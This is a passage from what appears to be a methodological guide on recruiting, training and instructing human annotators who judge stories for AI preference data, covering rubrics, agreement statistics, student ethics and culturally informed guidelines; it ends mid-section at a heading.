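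Alternatively, stories may contain a sign of creativity that almost anyone can see. In *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues (2022) measured how much a story connects unrelated ideas. An early language model called BERT represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and the story's score is the average distance between these lists. A story about posting a letter to a grandmother with family news would score much lower than one in which the grandmother writes to an alien species to prevent a war.

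Across more than 3,500 short narratives, these scores predicted the creativity ratings of experts and non-experts equally well. For some tasks, they explained up to 72% of the variation in human ratings. Both groups apparently reward unusual combinations of ideas. A three-line poem has little room for such combinations, and every poem in the 2008 study was about science fiction, so students may have had fewer of them to judge by. Nobody has tested this explanation on those poems.

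If it is right, students may match experts less well on stories from current models. Amateur stories written in ten minutes vary widely, and the best ones may stand out. Two polished stories from the same model may have equally unusual ideas and differ mainly in voice or restraint, which untrained readers in the imitation contest seldom mentioned.

Kaufman and Baer accept novices as judges when the research is about novices' taste, when earlier work shows that novices match experts on the same kind of text, or when training has made their ratings agree with experts' ratings. The evidence on training is thin. In one study, five people looked at drawings alongside experts' scores, then rated 20 new drawings. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with artists' ratings, but all five had graduate training in psychology, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

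### Limits and safeguards

Students don't need to match experts if a developer wants the taste of general readers, but they are not a cross-section of those readers. The 106 students who rated the poems attended one Californian university, 81 of them were women, and their average age was 21. The group was ethnically mixed, with 42 European American and 37 Hispanic students, so a pool can be ethnically diverse but narrow in other traits. To widen the age range, a project can recruit from evening classes or hire older readers, and reserve a fixed share of the votes for them.

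Social class is harder to assess because these studies do not report it. Students with jobs or children have less time to earn optional credit, so paying wages and recruiting at community colleges would help include them. Many people never go to university, and including them requires recruiting readers from outside education.

Dorkin and colleagues' student pool suited a test of Estonian, but a project that covers ten countries can't recruit all its students from one campus. It could work with a university department in each country, and should describe the results as the judgement of students there, not of the country's readers in general.

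International students may also be judging texts in a second or third language. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics undergraduates, none of them native English speakers, labelled emotion and evaluation in English transcripts of TED talks. They practised and annotated in class over a semester, with two students per text. Agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative was moderate for some subjects and very low for others, such as history and psychology. One student marked a speaker's memory of getting "really badly lost" as containing no evaluation.

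Imamovic and colleagues attribute the students' disagreements to limited English, fatigue, varying interest and a lack of time for pairs to discuss them. Students with excellent English also disagreed, so language was probably only part of the problem, though there were no native speakers for comparison. For fiction, the simplest safeguard is to let people judge stories in their first language. If that isn't possible, a short test with an ironic or understated passage would reveal more than a grammar test. Second-language readers should stay in the pool if the model's users will include people like them, but their labels should include the language they normally read in.

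The most serious ethical problem arises when the researcher also teaches the students. They may join because they fear a lower grade or want a good reference, and they may choose the answers they think the teacher wants. Dorkin and colleagues reduced the second risk by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order. A quarter of the volunteers didn't finish, which suggests that students felt able to stop.

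A project can reduce the pressure further by separating the teaching from the research. A colleague who doesn't grade the students should invite them, collect the consent forms and keep the list of names. The teacher should receive only the credit totals, preferably after marking is over. Students who decline need another way to earn the same credit in about the same time, because they have little choice if the alternative to a two-hour annotation task is a ten-page essay.

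Students should get credit for attentive work, not for agreeing with the teacher or the majority, because rewarding agreement gives them a reason to guess the popular answer. Their attention still needs checking, since Donhauser and colleagues couldn't rule out that some students or crowd workers used language models despite a ban. A five-minute conversation about two stories, ideally with someone other than the teacher, is an easy check to arrange on a campus.

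Students who annotate as part of a class should decide separately whether to donate their labels, because they can learn from comparing stories without agreeing to train a model. Consent for one use may not cover another. Donhauser and colleagues' participants signed a form that allowed research use, so a company would need to ask them again before training a commercial product on their labels. The form should tell students who owns the model and what it is for, which professional writers also need to know. It should also give the last date for withdrawing, because removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult.

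## Setting the question and the rubric, and training annotators to use them

Before annotators can judge a story, a project has to decide what question they will answer. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) describes two approaches. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, and the data show how much people differ. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators all apply one written standard, whether or not they agree with it, and the data can be used to train a model to apply that standard consistently. Röttger and colleagues want projects to choose one openly, because mixing the two serves neither purpose well.

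In an experiment on hate speech, annotators who followed a detailed guideline agreed with each other far more than those who used their own idea of what was hateful. A short definition didn't improve agreement, so a project that wants annotators to apply one standard needs a detailed guideline.

For stories, an own-view question might be "Which of these would you rather have read?" and a one-standard question might be "Which of these better meets the criteria below?" A bare "Which story is better?" doesn't tell annotators which kind of judgment to make, so one will report what they enjoyed, another will guess what a teacher would say, and nobody can tell from the votes who did which.

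The choice also determines what counts as a mistake. In the invented example about the noisy neighbour, the third annotator preferred story B, in which two people talk at length about how lonely cities are. That vote can't be wrong if the question was about the annotator's own taste. But if the guidelines include the workshop rule that a story should show and not tell, that conversation counts against B, and the annotator has misapplied the standard.

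A general chatbot has users with many tastes, so questions that ask annotators for their own views suit it better. Asking annotators to apply a single standard makes sense for a publisher with a house style, or for testing whether a model has mastered a particular craft.

### Choosing between two texts or scoring each one

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, partly because researchers have assumed that people choose between two texts more reliably than they score one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having the same people do both tasks. They used 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset, each with a conversation and two chatbot replies. Half the items concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness.

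The annotators were 33 students in a graduate computer science course, who had an hour of training. Two of them judged each item. They scored each reply from 1 to 5. At a different time, with the items in a new order, they chose the better reply or declared no preference. If they chose one, they marked whether it was a little or much better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

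| | Choosing between replies | Scoring each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators gave the same answer (first, second or no preference) | 59% | 54% |
| The annotators favoured opposite replies | 19% | 14% |
| Kappa for which reply was better | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kappa for the full answer, with near misses counting less | 0.43 | 0.48 |

(For scoring, the first three rows treat the reply with the higher score as the preferred one.)

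Comparisons produced slightly more identical answers and slightly more opposite ones, so these results don't suggest that comparisons are more reliable. The study used chatbot conversations, though, and results for stories could differ.

The same person's answers also changed between formats. An annotator's choice matched their own scores on only 60% of items and contradicted them on 12%. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, but nobody did the same task twice, so some of these changes could be people changing their minds. A project can check this by having annotators repeat a few items in the same format.

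With agreement so similar, practical differences matter more. The main advantage of scoring is that a project can look for suitable pairs afterwards. For each prompt in WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset of English and Chinese pairs in *Beyond Correctness*, 20 language models wrote five responses each, and about 85 of the 100 passed the automated filter. Scoring them takes 85 judgements per annotator, while comparing every pair would take 3,570, more than a project could sensibly attempt.

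On the other hand, a coarse scale hides small preferences. If three readers all give two stories a 2, the scores show no preference, even if all three like the same story better. Scores also become inconsistent when an annotator gets stricter. A story that would have earned a 2 on Monday gets a 1 on Friday, though the writing is the same. In a comparison, the reader judges both stories in the same mood.

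Comparisons suit projects that want annotators' own views, and asking whether the preferred piece is a little or much better takes only a moment. Scores suit projects that want annotators to apply one standard, because each score can have a written description. A project that switches format halfway through shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

### A four-level rubric and eight hours of training

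WritingPreferenceBench is a good case to follow in detail because *Beyond Correctness* includes most of what the annotators saw. The annotators worked from these four levels:

| Score | Everyday comparison | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Professionally published work, for example in a literary magazine | Original, engaging, often surprising |
| 2 | A well-written but standard university essay, or a competent product manual | Sound structure, predictable content |
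| 1 | A middle-school essay | Rigid template, awkward or needlessly technical words |
| 0 | Elementary-school or illiterate writing | Nonsense, wrong topic, or mostly a repeat of the prompt |

The comparisons are a simple way to give the numbers a shared meaning. Most people have a rough idea of what a middle-school essay is like, but they may interpret "lacks creative engagement" very differently. However, the comparisons rank writing by level of schooling, which works poorly for some genres, such as the fables in the dataset, because a good fable may use sentences a child could write.

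The two descriptions of a score of 1 also differ. The main text of *Beyond Correctness* describes it as technically correct writing without creative engagement, while the annotators' guidelines also allow a 1 for text with significant problems, including a response in the wrong language. The difference matters because the dataset is meant to compare texts without checkable faults. The median score of a rejected text is 2 in the English half but 1 in the Chinese half, so some of the Chinese rejections may reflect faults that a proofreader could have found.

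The chosen English texts average 2.91 out of 3, so annotators considered nearly all of them fit to publish. Perhaps the team had enough responses to find excellent ones, or the annotators were generous about what a magazine would accept. Either way, much of the English dataset depends on how four people distinguished predictable writing from original writing.

Beyond the four levels, annotators had criteria for all writing and for each genre. All writing should be clear, unambiguous and not too ornate. Narratives should have a beginning, development, climax and conclusion. Fiction should show events through action, dialogue and detail, and its characters should stay consistent. A humorous piece should deliberately break conventional logic, and may use puns, homophones or "serious nonsense".

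Most of this is reasonable advice, but it also reflects a particular taste. Quiet stories without a climax and stories with ambiguous endings start at a disadvantage. A model trained on these labels would learn that preference.

The prompts set part of the standard before anyone wrote a rubric. Two creative writing instructors drafted the idea for each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded it, and the instructors revised it until they agreed, usually over three to five rounds. One prompt requires a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator that opens with sensory details and presents the refrigerator as a guardian of family memories. A poet who found that approach sentimental would have little room to try another, and annotators would never see what else the poet might have written.

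The team hired 11 annotators through a professional annotation service, four for English and seven for Chinese. To qualify, they had to critique sample texts, justify their views in line with the rubric, and show in a questionnaire that they knew the main genres. This test, like OpenAI's ranking task in 2022, tends to select people who already think like the researchers, which is defensible for a project that applies a single standard.

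All 11 then completed eight hours of training:

1. They received instruction on the rubric and on the kinds of quality it covers.
2. They scored 50 practice texts and discussed their disagreements as a group. The team calls these "consensus examples", which suggests that the texts already had agreed scores.
3. They did a final calibration round, in which the team measured how well they agreed.

The team does not report the level of agreement in that round or in the real scoring that followed. This is a serious gap because the two-out-of-three rule removed pairs without a majority, so the finished pairs would look orderly even if the annotators had disagreed constantly. The team also doesn't report how many pairs failed this rule, which would help show how much the annotators disagreed.

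Three people scored each text and only four worked in English, so each English annotator must have scored about three-quarters of the English texts on average. One person's habits could affect much of the dataset, and training the annotators together makes them more likely to share those habits.

### Quizzes, batch checks and pilot rounds

Training can also be shorter. For *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 fluent English speakers to assess advice that language models had written about very short stories. The researchers had deliberately damaged many of the stories, for example by deleting a sentence. The annotators completed a tutorial with examples, then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated.

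The researchers kept checking annotators' work after the quiz. After each batch, they calculated each person's agreement with the others, their median time per story and how much that time varied. They graded the work of anyone with unusual figures by hand, rather than dismissing people on the figures alone. When someone failed this review, other annotators redid the work, which affected about 360 of roughly 5,760 responses, or 6%. Annotators also had to write their own advice before seeing the model's, which made it harder to skip reading the story.

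The hand grading is important for subjective work, because it gives a careful reader with rare taste a chance to pass.

All 64 annotators had the same preparation, but their agreement varied greatly from question to question. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

| Question about the model's advice | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Does it only praise the story, or suggest changes? | 0.95 |
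| Is it specific to this story? | 0.61 |
| Does it address a real weakness? | 0.40 |
| Does it address the story's biggest problem? | 0.33 |
| If it calls the story perfect, do you agree? | 0.15 |

Annotators agree most on what the advice contains and least on whether the story is good enough. They had the same tutorial for both questions, so a low alpha on whether the story is good enough is weak evidence of bad training. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators that the answer to this question might be subjective, and they attribute the low agreement to that. Training annotators until they agreed on it would probably mean teaching them an opinion.

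A pilot round can test a group of annotators before the real work begins. In *EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20 graduate students scored illustrated explanations of school science and mathematics problems on seven qualities. In training, they saw one good and one bad example of each quality and discussed borderline cases. They then scored five practice explanations. Anyone who agreed too little with the group received more feedback, though the paper doesn't state the cut-off. Alpha across all the qualities exceeded 0.60, which the team considered high enough to proceed.

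In the real scoring, alpha was 0.84 for logical coherence but only 0.32 for the layout of diagrams and 0.30 for their visual consistency. The training had emphasized those two visual qualities because the team expected them to be subjective. A threshold on average alpha can easily miss such low agreement. The seven final figures average 0.61, so a pilot with the same seven figures would have passed a threshold of 0.60.

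A story project should therefore check agreement on each criterion separately in its pilot. If annotators agree about plot but not about voice, the project could train them more, rewrite the voice criterion, drop it, or accept that readers differ. Five items are too few to settle much, since one odd story can change the result.

### Weekly meetings and the causes of disagreement

Training can also continue throughout a project. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a German computer science course in which six student helpers and three senior staff graded students' work during the semester. They graded research proposals on 36 criteria and students' reviews of one another's proposals on 24. They graded the first proposals together and met every week to discuss hard cases.

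Only one of the original graders graded each piece of work, so there is no direct measure of how well the meetings worked. After the course, three doctoral researchers and a student helper graded the drafts and reviews again. They had the same written guidelines, a recorded calibration video and a discussion with experienced graders. Average alpha between the original and later grades was 0.20 for proposals and 0.13 for reviews.

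Those low figures partly reflect different instructions. The original graders had to give students the benefit of the doubt because real grades were at stake, and the later ones did not. On many criteria, nearly everyone also received the same mark, which can make alpha very low even when graders rarely differ. The safest conclusion is that a video and a meeting did not make two groups with different instructions interchangeable. A fiction project that replaces its annotators halfway through should expect the same problem.

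The most useful part of the study is the search for reasons behind the disagreements. Zyska and colleagues looked at individual criteria and found quite different problems, which call for different remedies:

| What happened | Likely cause | Sensible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One grader produced every disagreement about whether required metadata was present | That grader misunderstood the task | Retrain one person |
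| Graders disagreed about whether renamed headings meant that a student hadn't used the template | The rule was unclear | Rewrite the rule |
| The later group scored 0.31 points lower on how concretely a proposal set out its problem | One group was stricter | Agree on example scores, or adjust for strictness |
| Graders rarely called a research problem irrelevant, and did so for different proposals | Personal judgement, or chance | Ask for reasons and keep both marks |

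Only the first of these four problems is clearly a failure of training. If project staff respond to a single low agreement figure by sending everyone to another calibration meeting, annotators may learn to repeat the group's judgments, which would hide all four problems.

### What training achieves

Early attempts to train people to recognize machine-written text had little success. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues found that untrained people did no better than chance at telling human writing from that of GPT-3, a 2020 model. They then tried training people with detailed instructions, annotated examples and paired examples, but accuracy reached 55% at best and did not improve significantly across stories, news and recipes. The study shows that brief training can fail to improve people's judgments, but it is weak evidence about longer training in taste, partly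 because its task had a right answer.

In *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects*, Weigle (1998) studied eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters of English placement essays before and after training. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent. Training narrowed that difference and made most raters more consistent with themselves, but some remained significantly harsher than others. Weigle concluded that training is better at making raters predictable than at making them give identical scores.

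This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a range of tastes among annotators. A reader who gives the same answer a week later is useful even if it differs from everyone else's. This also suggests measuring the two effects separately, which calibration rounds seldom do.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent before-and-after measurement. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology assessed chatbots' replies to people seeking mental-health support. Each made about 400 judgements, attended a workshop about their disagreements, then made another 400 on different items. The researchers compared both rounds with the answers of three experts who had written the scoring scheme.

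Six reviewers moved closer to the experts, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh moved 0.9 points further away, and the team dropped that person. The reported average gain of 4.6 points covers only the six who stayed, and the average for all seven is 3.8 points.

The 3.8 figure may be too high or too low, because the second set of items could have been easier or harder than the first, and no untrained group did both rounds for comparison. The two reviewers who gained most had started with the lowest and third-lowest agreement, and people with unusually low results often improve the next time anyway. With 400 judgements in each round, chance alone could move one person's result by about six points.

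The preparation was expensive for what looks like a modest gain. Badawi and colleagues spent $2,500 on expert calibration and writing the manual, and $1,500 on training reviewers. Together, these made up 38% of the $10,528 cost of human evaluation. Some of that money went toward making the scheme clearer, which would have been necessary anyway.

The experts wrote the scheme, ran the training and supplied the correct answers, so a reviewer could move closer to them either by understanding the definitions or by merely learning what they liked. Measuring agreement with the experts can't distinguish the two. That may be less urgent for a clinical scheme, where the experts know more than the reviewers, but it is the main problem for stories.

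### Misunderstanding or taste

The Consensual Assessment Technique forbids training judges because, if a researcher taught them a definition of creativity, their agreement would show that the training had worked and would no longer be evidence about the works.

The argument is strong for experienced poets and weaker for newly hired annotators. Two students in the German restaurant-review study misread an instruction, which was an error rather than a difference in taste. Even under the technique, judges get instructions on how to use the scale, but they must not be taught which works are creative.

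That suggests a sensible limit on training for projects that ask annotators for their own views. Annotators can learn how the screen works, that they must finish both stories, and what to do with a story that stops mid-sentence. They can also learn that "original" doesn't have to mean "bizarre", but not which story the trainer prefers. This is difficult because trainers often explain a word with examples, which reflect their own taste. Someone who sees five "original" stories with cold endings may conclude that warm endings are unoriginal.

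The shift in annotators' votes after training is better evidence of what they learned than a rise in agreement, which can't distinguish one lesson from another. Suppose 30% of untrained readers answer at random because they skimmed or misread the question, while the other 70% choose story B 60% of the time. B's share is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 57%. If training turns the random voters into attentive readers with the same taste as the others, B's share rises to 60%.

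Removing random errors can widen B's lead but not reverse it. If trained readers choose B only 30% of the time, the training must have changed something besides random error. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B's score would go from 0.28 above A's to 0.85 below it, and a developer using those scores would train a model to write stories that untrained readers like less.

A shared misunderstanding could also cause such a reversal. If most untrained readers thought "original" meant "bizarre", a good explanation might rightly change the winner. To separate this from the trainer's influence, a project needs at least two trainers with different tastes. This invented experiment would do it:

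1. Recruit 90 readers in the same way and divide them at random into three groups of 30. One group gets no training, and each of the others gets a different trainer. All 90 see the same question and rubric on the screen.
2. Choose 50 pairs that no one has used in training. In ten of them, one story has an obvious fault. In the other 40, both are competent. Before the training starts, each trainer privately records a preference for every pair.
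3. Have all 90 readers judge the 50 pairs. A week later, they judge ten of the competent pairs again, with the stories in the opposite order.
4. Compare the groups on the faults they caught, how often they repeated their own choices, and how often they agreed with each trainer.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Trained readers catch more faults and repeat their choices more often, but the same stories win | Training removed confusion |
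| Both trained groups change their preferences in the same direction | Training corrected a common misreading, or the trainers share a taste |
| Each trained group moves towards its own trainer's preferences | The trainers passed on their taste |
| Nothing changes | The training wasn't worth its cost |

The second result is ambiguous, so the trainers should come from different backgrounds, perhaps a literary editor and a writer of popular romance. Readers should also give reasons for a few of their choices. A reader who says "I thought the strangest story was supposed to win" has probably misread the instructions.

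If readers' rates of agreement with a trainer typically vary by about ten percentage points, groups of 30 are enough to detect an average difference of about five points. At four minutes per pair and $15 an hour, the judging would cost $5,400. Training 60 people would add $900 for a one-hour session or $7,200 for an eight-hour programme. These costs are high for a small project, which could instead run a smaller version with one trainer and an untrained group, and ask readers for more reasons.

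None of the projects in this section made such a comparison. It would be especially valuable for WritingPreferenceBench, where untrained readers could judge a few hundred of the finished pairs. If they mostly chose the same texts as the annotators, the eight hours of training probably helped people apply a widely shared standard. The labels would still be useful if these readers often chose the rejected texts, but they would reflect one rubric's standard rather than what readers in general prefer.

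The third result in the table is less of a concern for a one-standard project, since its training is meant to pass on a standard. But the people running the project should know whose standard the annotators learned. If two trainers use the same written rubric and their groups of annotators judge differently, the rubric is incomplete and the trainers are filling the gaps.

Practice sessions can be a less expensive way to find out whether annotators are conforming to one another. Annotators should vote privately before and after each discussion, and the project should keep both sets of votes. In the discussion, people can explain what they noticed without having to reach a verdict. The session has worked if someone changes their vote because they had missed the ending. If everyone's votes move towards that of the most senior person in the room, the project should stop the discussions and use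 the first votes.

The same principle applies to later checks for drift. A one-standard project can include texts with agreed scores and see whether annotators still match them. An own-view project should instead repeat a few pairs that the annotator judged a month earlier. Some changes are normal, but a sudden rise in changed votes may mean that the annotator is tired, has started skimming or now understands the question differently. A short conversation can help show which.

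## Writing guidelines for work from different cultures

A rubric can mislead even careful, well-trained annotators when a story comes from a tradition they don't know. They may mistake a convention for an error, or admire a cliché that readers from that tradition are tired of. Cultural guidelines should prevent both, but few projects publish theirs. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, a 2026 review of datasets on culture, found annotator guidelines in only one of the works it covered.

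### Four instructions, with sample wording

The sample wording here is invented, for a project whose annotators score stories from several countries. The guideline first has to keep "unfamiliar to me" apart from "badly written":

> Before you lower a score, point to the passage that bothers you and explain what it does badly. If your only complaint is that you have never seen a story do this, leave the score alone and tick "unfamiliar".

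The annotators in *JuICE* (2026) highlighted each passage they thought wrong in chatbot answers, labelled the error as cultural or linguistic, and explained it. Another annotator then checked each reported error.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) requires annotators who can't decide between two scores to give the lower one. That may suit a test of cultural knowledge, where a doubtful answer is often wrong, but it would do harm when judging stories, because unfamiliar stories would get lower scores whatever their quality. Suppose readers hesitate between neighbouring scores on 40% of foreign stories and 10% of local ones. Compared with choosing between the two scores at random, the rule lowers the average foreign score by 0.20 and the average local score by 0.05, so foreign stories look 0.15 points worse even if they are just as good.

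Annotators also need to know which conventions apply, preferably in a note beside the story instead of on page 30 of a manual:

> This story is meant to be told aloud. In this tradition a refrain usually returns word for word, and listeners may join in. Don't lower the score for this repetition, but you can lower it if the refrain is dull or the story doesn't develop.

People who read or tell such stories should write the note. Offence needs a question of its own, because a well-written story can contain an offensive character and an inoffensive one can be dull:

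> Score the writing first. Then answer separately: would this story offend many readers in this community? Which readers, and why?

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) separates the two in a similar way. Annotators give one score for how strongly people in a country would react if someone broke the norm, and another for the overall quality of the test item. The top of the first scale means most of the population would be strongly offended, so annotators have to consider their compatriots' reactions as well as their own.

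Two models can have nearly the same average score but different problems, so a developer who sees only the averages won't know what to fix. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), native Arabic speakers rated six models' replies to 1,623 sensitive questions from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and wrote a reason for every score. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84, and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, averaged 3.83. But 28% of the reasons for Gemini's low scores were about a secular or Western framing, and only 6% were about errors of fact or scripture. For Fanar, the figures were 6% and 29%.

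Finally, annotators need permission to pass:

> If the story depends on a custom, a saying or a literary form that you don't know, choose "pass to another reader". You earn the same whether you judge the story or pass it on.

The sentence about pay matters because annotators who are paid only for finished items have a reason to guess instead of passing. But passing can leave an item with fewer judges. *ExCAM* (2026) let its four annotators skip samples in languages they didn't speak. Three people judged each of the 80 English samples, but only two judged each of the 20 in German, Chinese or Japanese. A project should therefore recruit replacement annotators before it lets people pass.

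The form also needs separate boxes for "I don't know" and "people here disagree", because another reader can't settle a question on which the culture has no consensus. In *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026), annotators answered questions from their own experience, without search engines or AI, and marked a question "not applicable" if their culture had no clear consensus.

### A folk tale under two guidelines

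Suppose a prompt asks for a folk tale about a girl who must cross three rivers to fetch medicine. In one response, the river tale, she sings the same four lines at every river and gets the same answer each time. The other response, a retelling, has the same plot but no song, and it describes each crossing differently.

Version 1 of the guideline is the four-level rubric from *Beyond Correctness*, in which writing that follows a rigid template scores 1. The rubric's example is a subheading at the start of every paragraph, but a reader who doesn't know the tradition could reasonably apply the description to three identical songs. Version 2 adds the note about refrains. The tale, its tradition and the scores are invented. The last column applies that dataset's rule for accepting a pair, including its minimum score gap of 1.

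| Readers and guideline | River tale | Retelling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outsiders, version 1 | 1, 1, 2 (mean 1.33) | 2, 3, 2 (mean 2.33) | Retelling chosen |
| Three other outsiders, version 2 | 2, 2, 3 (mean 2.33) | 2, 3, 2 (mean 2.33) | No pair |
| Three readers from the tradition, version 2 | 3, 3, 2 (mean 2.67) | 2, 1, 2 (mean 1.67) | River tale chosen |

A reward model trained on labels like the first would learn that folk tales are better without refrains. The note raises the river tale's score by a full point, which keeps the wrong label out of the data. The score still isn't right, because the outsiders now know that repetition is allowed but can't tell a good refrain from an ordinary one. Readers who grew up with such tales notice that the third song, though identical to the earlier ones, has become a lament, because by then the girl knows she is too late.

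The note could also make outsiders too lenient, for example toward a tale that a model has padded by pasting in the same paragraph three times. To check for this, a project can include a few tales that readers from the tradition consider pointlessly repetitive and see whether the outsiders still mark them down.

### Finding the stories that need local readers

Few projects can afford a specialist for every story, so organizers need to identify the stories that depend on local knowledge. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) developed labels for this kind of dependence using exam questions. The questions came from MMLU, an English multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that developers often translate to test models in other languages. Two hundred annotators reviewed 2,850 questions and marked whether a correct answer depended on knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English.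 At least three people reviewed each question, and a label was kept if at least half of them applied it.

They found that 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive, meaning that at least one of the three labels applied. Among questions with a single culture label, 86.5% concerned Western culture. The ranking of 14 models also depended on the type of question. Compared with the ranking on the whole sample, the ranking on sensitive questions had 5.7 changes on average, and the ranking on the others had 3.4. Part of that difference is probably an artefact, because the sensitive questions are a much smaller part of the sample.

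A story has no correct answer, so annotators need a different question, perhaps "What would a reader need to know to see why the ending matters?" This question may be enough without a separate overall label. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three native annotators per item recorded both the type of knowledge required and an overall label for 500 items in five languages. The majority's overall label matched the one implied by the type for 490 items. The type is also more useful than the overall label because it shows whether a story needs an annotator who speaks the dialect, has lived in the place, or reads the genre.

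A language model could do the first sort, though it may flag too much. *MuBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o labelled far more test items as culturally sensitive than human experts did. Everything it flagged was removed, which makes some sense for a general test that has to work in 61 languages. A story project that did the same would lose its most local work, so it should send flagged stories to local readers instead.

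### Matching readers to the material

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected native speakers' preferences on 3,490 culture-specific questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators gathered the questions and rated nine language models' answers from 1 to 10. The guidelines required annotators to have lived in the culture for more than five years. The Chinese and Arab annotators earned $18 an hour. Nine more people then rated samples of 75 questions each, and agreement was very high (alpha between 0.84 and 0.92).

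The instructions largely explain that agreement. Guo and colleagues describe the task as ranking answers by cultural appropriateness, but they told annotators to consider accuracy, relevance and detail, and to rely on a reference answer. Annotators had to score any answer with wrong information below 6. The team also left out controversial topics. The annotators therefore mostly agreed about which answers were correct, which is no evidence that two people would agree on which of two Chinese stories is more moving.

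The ratings were still useful for training. Guo and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the best- and worst-rated answers, and its average score from GPT-4o on the Chinese test questions rose from 3.78 to 4.88 out of 10. The best result from a general preference dataset was 4.16.

They also asked native speakers which test questions they could answer without looking anything up. Native speakers said they could answer 87% to 100% of the questions on social norms. For proverbs, slang and literature, they said they could answer 56% in Chinese, 23% in Japanese and 20% in Arabic. Each figure rests on only about 30 questions, but the pattern is what one would expect, since most people know their own country's table manners and far fewer know its classical poetry. Being a citizen or native speaker is therefore not enough to qualify someone to judge a traditional form.

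Local readers are also better at finding faults. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 19 people from five African communities judge 199 illustrated AI stories about everyday life with diabetes. The judges noticed a Zimbabwean dish in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories, a traditional Xhosa dance described as a food, and Brazilian grammar in stories set in Mozambique. Other stories had no errors but felt generic, including one that "anybody from any culture could narrate". Most outsiders would have missed all these faults because the stories were fluent.

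Projects define a local reader in different ways. *Cultivar* (2026), a translation benchmark, relied mostly on language researchers who also became co-authors.

| Source | Annotators | Who qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 9, plus 9 to check agreement | Native speakers with over five years in the culture |
| Altinisik and colleagues | Three per reply, from five Arab regions | Native Arabic speakers |
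| Ochieng and colleagues | 19 in five communities | People who identify with the community, have lived in its region and regularly use its language |
| *JuICE* | 44 in four countries | Native speakers who have spent at least half their lives in the country |
| *Cultivar* | Mostly researchers | People who know both languages and have lived in the place |

The requirement of half a lifetime excludes many migrants, while the other rules admit people who left long ago. The better choice depends on the story. Someone who left Dhaka in 1995 may judge a folk tale very well but current slang poorly.

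### Prompts and rubrics in two languages

*Beyond Correctness* adapts the prompts to each language but keeps one rubric. Its English prompts avoid references to any particular English-speaking culture. The Chinese prompts parallel the English ones in structure but follow conventions common in Mandarin writing. A separate bilingual team reviewed a sample of pairs to check whether both groups of annotators applied the scale the same way, but the paper doesn't report the sample size or the result.

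The English half provides little evidence of how people or models judge culturally specific work, because its prompts are neutral to be fair to annotators from different countries. The paper reports at least 20 pairs per category in each language, but its 600 Chinese pairs are too few to put 20 in each of 51 categories. Most of the accuracy figures for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so that category probably has 11 Chinese pairs, too few to show whether models judge Chinese poetry better or worse than English poetry.

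Translating prompts is cheaper than adapting them, but it keeps the original culture's assumptions. A translated request for a story about Thanksgiving is still about an American holiday. *The Art of Asking* (2025) compared models trained on data generated from translated prompts with models trained on data from culturally adapted ones. Adaptation raised accuracy on culturally sensitive questions from 60.5% to 67.0%, and on other questions from 67.7% to 70.0%. Models trained on data from prompts that were only reworded to sound natural scored 63.5% on the sensitive questions, so better language may account for about half of the gain on those questions. With 200 questions of each type in three languages, these differences are only suggestive, and the test measured knowledge rather than storytelling.

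Translation can also change what the models write. When Altinisik and colleagues translated their Arabic prompts into English, the average score fell for five of six models, including a drop from 3.92 to 3.26 for Gemini 3.1. Software translated the replies back into Arabic before a model scored them. This process could account for some of the drop, although the team's own check suggested that it preserved the relevant differences.

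Locally written prompts are better for training data, since users will write their own prompts too. To compare languages, a project can add a small set of prompts translated in both directions. Translators need permission to keep original cultural references, so that a story about a Japanese tea ceremony is still about one after translation. *Cultivar* let annotators do this sparingly, where replacing a reference was unnecessary, inappropriate or difficult.

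The choice between shared and local rubrics is harder, and none of these projects compared the two directly. A shared rubric makes scores look comparable, but a requirement such as having a climax, as in *Beyond Correctness*, penalises writing from every tradition that doesn't fit it. Local rubrics avoid that, but a 3 on one may not be comparable to a 3 on another. A sensible compromise is to share the score levels and give each genre its own notes, as in version 2 of the river-tale guideline. To test whether the notes matter, the project could withhold them from a random half of the readers and see which winners differ between the two halves.

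### Testing whether a 3 means the same in two groups

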